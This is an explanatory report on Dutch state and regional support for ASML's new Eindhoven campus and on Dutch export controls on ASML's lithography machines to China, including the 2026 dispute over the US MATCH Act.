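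TU/e gains less from the Beethoven money than the amount suggests, because the money partly makes up for cuts elsewhere in the same budget. The university had planned to grow from about 13,000 students to 15,000 by 2025, but inflation and more than €1 billion in announced cuts to higher education hindered this. In July 2024, it expected to reach 15,000 in 2030 with the Beethoven money.

Neither the minister's letter of September 2025 nor the region's account of May 2026 contains figures for extra enrolments or graduates. It is also still early, because a student whom the campaign recruited for a two-year master's starting in September 2026 will not graduate until 2028. In May 2026 the state and the region wanted to adapt the system to the region's needs before a second round of funding in summer 2027. The economy minister has since given notice of another multi-year subsidy for the plan (Herbert,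 2026, *Melden voornemen beschikken incidentele subsidies meerjarig karakter 2026*).

The number of people the industry needs is also uncertain. The cabinet's figure of 72,000 extra people by 2030 had fallen to 38,000 by July 2024, including 26,000 in Brainport (Directoraat-generaal Bedrijfsleven & Innovatie, *Kamerbrief Nationaal Versterkingsplan van Microchip-talent*, 2024). The lower figure covers only people with technical training from vocational schools, universities of applied sciences and universities. The higher one probably includes other staff, and perhaps replacements for people who leave, since 72,000 new jobs would have more than doubled the industry's workforce in six years.

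According to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Postma* (2025), the regions expected to train about 33,000 people, which is fewer than even the lower figure. The minister said employers would also have to keep more of their technicians and raise productivity.

### Local objections

In March several parties on Eindhoven's council worried about the pressure that tens of thousands of new residents and workers would put on the region. The largest party, PRO, voted for the campus, but in October its council leader, Eva de Bruijn, asked whether the city would stay in balance if ASML expanded while homes and amenities had to wait for electricity. De Bruijn said the party had not known in March how serious the grid problem would become. PRO was partly questioning its own aldermen, as it has three on the city's executive, more than either of its partners.

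The municipalities' main complaint to the state is about schools and other public amenities, which they consider essential to keeping residents' support for growth. The region and three ministries worked out a new approach to school buildings, but the cabinet's spring 2026 budget included no money for it. The state said it understood the region's disappointment and would help look for funding. The full electricity grid is also delaying new care facilities.

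The city and ASML have responded mainly by pointing to their contributions. Stijn Steenbakkers, the alderman responsible for Brainport, said the city had to invest in new roads as well as collect money for the land, and that ASML did more than the law required. ASML says it invests with its partners in affordable housing, training and equal opportunity. Techzine reports that ASML, NXP and Philips together contributed €219 million to investments in the region. These contributions are substantial, but they do not address De Bruijn's point that ASML can get power in the coming years while many homes cannot.

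The state and the region had planned to make decisions about the grid, and to discuss funding for schools and amenities, at the BO Brainport meeting on 12 October 2026. The cabinet announced a €740 million package four days later, but it was for transport only. The province's announcement does not mention the meeting, so it is unclear whether the ministers settled the package there. Two electricity measures, the housing pilots and the wider crisis approach, followed in November.

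### Did the package keep ASML in Eindhoven?

Given the order of events, Beethoven could have influenced ASML's decision about the campus. ASML warned that it might expand abroad, the cabinet presented Beethoven, and ASML signed its letter of intent within weeks. Sterling called the campus a vote of confidence in the Dutch authorities after that threat. But plans for the site began around September 2023, according to Omroep Brabant, about half a year before the package. A letter of intent for a campus this size also takes time to prepare, so ASML and the city were probably negotiating it while the ministries were still working on Beethoven.

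The package did not settle the matter either. In February 2025, almost a year later, ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said the company needed clarity about conditions in the Netherlands within two to three years, and named electricity and nitrogen as obstacles. ASML started building after it had a zoning plan, a nitrogen permit and priority on the grid. The €2.51 billion budget included none of these, although the covenant promised help with the grid. Most of the roads and homes in the budget were unfinished when ASML started building, so only the promise of them can have influenced the company.

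At the groundbreaking, Fouquet said that growing global demand required continuous investment. Fouquet also credited cooperation with all levels of Dutch government for making the campus possible, and thanked the city of Eindhoven in particular. The announcement does not mention Beethoven. A company is unlikely to play down its hosts' help at a groundbreaking, so the thanks are weak evidence that the help mattered, but the city did buy the land, change the zoning and prepare the site.

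Demand explains why ASML needed another factory, but the company's suppliers and experienced staff more likely explain why it chose Eindhoven. The new site is about 7 km from its main factories, and ASML says it wants to keep key activities closely connected within the region. These ties existed before Project Beethoven and would have given ASML reason to expand in Eindhoven without it. But ASML could not have built there without a permit and a power connection, which these ties would not have provided.

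Government action probably made the campus possible, with the permits and the priority for power mattering more than the money. The budget may have helped convince ASML that the state would deal with the other obstacles. It is still unclear how much of the campus ASML will build. The company has paid for half the land, and even the full price of €171 million is about 0.5% of its 2025 sales, too little to commit it to the later phases if it finds better conditions elsewhere.

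## Dutch export licences and ASML's sales to China

ASML needs a Dutch export licence to ship its more advanced machines outside the European Union. The government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and later restricted more and more DUV machines, mostly under pressure from the United States. ASML's sales to China still more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. Since then, they have fallen sharply as a share of its total sales, but much less in euros.

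### How a licence works

An export licence covers a particular shipment or group of shipments, and the government decides on it case by case:

1. ASML checks whether the machine meets a technical description on the EU's control list or the additional Dutch one.
2. If it does, ASML applies to the Central Import and Export Office, a part of Dutch Customs, and names the buyer and the intended use.
3. The foreign ministry assesses the risk, and the minister for foreign trade is responsible for the decision. The minister can also withdraw a licence later.

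The EU list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with both civil and military uses. The list covers EUV machines because their light has a wavelength below 193 nm. It covers DUV machines only if their resolution, calculated with a k1 of 0.35, is 45 nm or less. The best immersion machines have a calculated resolution of 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm, so they are not covered, although chipmakers reach 38 nm with them in practice.

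The Netherlands therefore needed its own rule to control immersion DUV. EU law lets a member state control products for reasons of public security even if they are not on the Wassenaar list, and the Dutch government did so by ministerial regulation in 2023. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, incorrectly states that the government cannot control products that are not on the list.

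In a letter to parliament in March 2023, the government said the new controls were meant to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons and other military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence on other countries, and preserve the Dutch lead in technology. The regulation does not mention China. It requires a licence for every destination outside the EU, so the government can approve a machine for Taiwan and refuse the same model for a factory in Shanghai.

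US law can also apply to a machine that ASML builds in Veldhoven, because the machine contains American parts and relies on American technology. For most products going to China, the US claims authority only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value. In October 2023 it lowered that threshold to zero for certain immersion DUV machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, so a single American part was enough. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has its own export controls on the same machine, so the Netherlands regained the decision over licensing these exports when it adopted a similar rule in 2024.

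### Which machines the Netherlands controls

| Date | Dutch decision | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No licence for the first EUV sale to China | EUV |
| 1 September 2023 | Licence required | Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and newer |
| 1 January 2024 | Existing licence partly withdrawn | NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i |
| 7 September 2024 | Licence required | Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| 1 April 2025 | Licence required | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

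The Dutch government stopped the EUV sale at the last minute under heavy US pressure (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026).

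The difference between the 2023 and 2024 rules is based on overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one layer of a chip on top of another. The NXT:2000i has an overlay error below 1.5 nm, while the NXT:1980i slightly misses that mark. Overlay matters most when a factory splits a pattern over several exposures, because each exposure has to line up with the last.

ASML had licences to ship its newest immersion machines to China until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024 it announced that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn the licence for two models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. The September 2024 rule changed less than it seemed to, because ASML already needed US permission to send the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to advanced Chinese factories. After the rule, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead.

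Chinese chipmakers can still buy dry DUV machines, which print without water and need no Dutch licence. They can also buy the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i if the Dutch government approves the factory and its purpose. In 2026 the dispute was about a US bill, the MATCH Act, rather than a further addition to the Dutch list.

### Why China's share rose and then fell

ASML publishes China's share of its system sales (new machines) and, separately, China's share of its total sales, which also include maintenance and upgrades. News reports often confuse the two. For example, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) applies the 33% share of system sales for 2025 to total revenue.

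| Year | China's share of system sales | China's share of total sales | Total sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 14% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 27–29% | about €9–9.5 billion |
| 2026 (expected) | – | around 20% | – |

China accounted for 27% to 29% of ASML's sales in 2025, depending on the source. CSIS gives the lower figure. The higher one is calculated from NL Times, which puts ASML's sales to China at €27 billion over three years, leaving about €9.5 billion for 2025.

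China's share of ASML's system sales started to rise before the first Dutch rule on DUV took effect. It was 8% in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second and 46% in the third. ASML attributed the rise mainly to old orders. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, it had delivered only about half of what Chinese customers wanted. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML used the free capacity to catch up.

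Chinese companies were also building many factories for less advanced chips, which can be made without EUV machines. They had good reason to buy early, since the Dutch government had announced the September 2023 rule months in advance and ASML's licences ran out at the end of the year. ASML's figures do not separate early buying from the backlog, but early buying clearly continued after 2023. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

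The controls cost ASML fairly little in this period. In January 2024 the company expected them to affect the equivalent of 10% to 15% of its 2023 system sales in China, or €0.6 billion to €1 billion. Its total sales to China still grew by almost €3 billion in 2024.

China's share of ASML's sales later fell, partly because ASML worked through the backlog and customers who had bought early needed fewer machines. At the same time, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States ordered far more equipment for AI chips, much of it EUV, which China cannot buy. Those orders lower China's share even if Chinese customers spend as much as before.

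ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit rose from €2.1 billion to €5 billion, as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Sales in the same quarter of 2025 were €7.5 billion. If China's share in each quarter matched its annual share, which was 29% in 2025 and is expected to be 20% in 2026, sales to China hardly changed, going from about €2.2 billion to about €2.3 billion, even though the share fell by almost a third.

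If China accounts for 20% of ASML's sales in 2026, total sales would have to reach about €47 billion for sales to China to match the €9.5 billion of 2025. Total sales would barely reach that level even if every quarter matched the third, so sales to China will probably be somewhat lower than in 2025. ASML's total sales are still at a record, although China's share of them has shrunk.

### What the MATCH Act would change

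The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a US bill with sponsors from both parties. It would press allies to copy US controls on chipmaking equipment, and would apply US controls to their companies if they refused. Members of the House of Representatives introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

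News reports usually describe the U.S. Senate's version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Within 60 days of its passage, the Commerce and State Departments would list the equipment and the Chinese factories it covers. They would also start talks with allies immediately. After 150 days, they would have to certify for each allied country either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to claim authority over that country's machines, either directly or by restricting the American parts inside them.

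The bill would remove most doubt about whether US law reaches an ASML machine. It covers almost every modern machine, because it applies to foreign products with any American content and even to products containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology.

The sponsor of the House bill, Michael Baumgartner, offered a milder text for the April committee session, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

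| | Senate bill | Baumgartner's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| New equipment | Licences denied | Licences normally denied |
| Servicing | Licences denied | Licence required |
| DUV | Names all immersion machines | Refers to US product codes |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment |

Both versions spare existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

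Under the Senate bill, China could no longer buy immersion machines for Chinese-owned factories, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML also could not install, repair or update the ones already there, or give technical advice by phone. The bill covers any tool that China does not make at comparable quality and in large enough numbers to meet 75% of demand. China's lithography industry meets only about 1% of the country's needs, according to CSIS, so the ban could easily extend to simpler DUV machines that don't use water. The bill's text therefore gave the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, a basis for warning that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

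Estimates of the damage differ because they assume different things:

- ASML's service revenue in China is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion, according to IO+.
- Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%, IO+ reports.
- The bank JPMorgan expects the bill to lower ASML's revenue in 2028 by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news report.

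Dassen's percentages would mean a loss of almost €5 billion on 2025 sales, several times the service revenue. They probably include lost sales of machines that customers would no longer buy if ASML could not maintain them. JPMorgan's estimate, about half of China's expected share for 2026, is plausible if ASML can sell some of the machines elsewhere. That is easier while customers are waiting for capacity than in a downturn.

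### The argument between Washington and The Hague

The MATCH Act's sponsors want to stop China from buying equipment it cannot make itself. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026) calls these tools "chokepoints" and says the bill would close loopholes for servicing and for individual companies. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, argues that current controls are a patchwork aimed at particular buyers, and that Beijing uses front companies to get around them. He also complains that US rules are stricter than those of allies, which he says "puts American companies last" (quoted in Office of Rep. Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*).

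The security argument has a solid technical basis, because Chinese engineers have used DUV machines and repeated exposures to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The complaint about competition explains why the bill targets allies, but it is a weaker reason for the Dutch government to cooperate, since ASML would have to give up sales so that American companies are not at a disadvantage.

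John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also tried to appeal to Dutch interests. He told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market.

The Dutch cabinet mainly objects to being coerced. In November 2026 the foreign ministry said that each country should set its own export rules and called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The cabinet was working with Brussels against the bill but also preparing for it to pass, according to Quell.

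The Netherlands is willing to work with the US on chips and joined a US chip pact in June 2026. That month, Sjoerdsma travelled to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act and said there that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction. This somewhat overstates how voluntary past cooperation was, because the Dutch rules of 2019 and 2023 followed heavy US pressure. But the Dutch government could still decide on each licence itself, and it would lose most of that freedom under the MATCH Act.

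The cabinet also fears that China would retaliate against the Netherlands for an American decision. In 2026 China adopted decrees with heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML could violate Chinese rules by obeying US ones. After the Dutch government intervened at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China's retaliation disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to stop production in Mexico.

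CSIS also objects that suddenly cutting off CXMT and YMTC, which depend on ASML's equipment, would reduce the supply of memory chips during a severe shortage. That would raise costs for the AI data centres that the US government wants built.

Parliament backed the cabinet on 26 November, when the Tweede Kamer called on Congress not to adopt the bill in its current form, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). In its letter it argued that the US risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports. On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that the cabinet would also write to Congress. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given the existing rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet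 waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

By 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act had not become law. Its supporters were still trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress expected to vote on before its holiday break. Attaching it would help because Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members who dislike one part rarely want to block the whole. 葉 reports that a European official said the White House had described the act as an initiative of Congress, so the Dutch government could not count on the president to stop it.

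### Have the controls slowed China down?

The ban on EUV exports has almost certainly held back China's most advanced chipmaking. Chinese factories have still made advanced chips with DUV, but at a higher cost and with fewer usable chips, so the ban has limited their output.

The effect of the DUV controls is harder to see because they came late, left time for stockpiling and still allow many sales. More than 300 of the DUV machines that China turned to after the EUV ban are thought to be running in Chinese factories, so a ban on new sales would take years to have its full effect. Stopping servicing would apply pressure faster. According to IO+, the factories' yields would start to decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Critics of the MATCH Act reply that Chinese chipmakers might learn to repair, modify and copy the machines themselves.

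China also appears to be trying harder to replace foreign equipment. In December 2025 it introduced a rule requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment domestically. The same month, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, which people close to the project thought was realistic by 2030. Dassen has argued that further limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster.

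ASML has a financial interest in that argument, and China was already subsidising its own equipment makers before the Dutch restricted DUV. The controls have given Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy from those companies, even when their machines are worse. But domestic lithography meets only about 1% of China's needs, so Chinese machine builders have so far not fully made up for what the country lost through the EUV ban.
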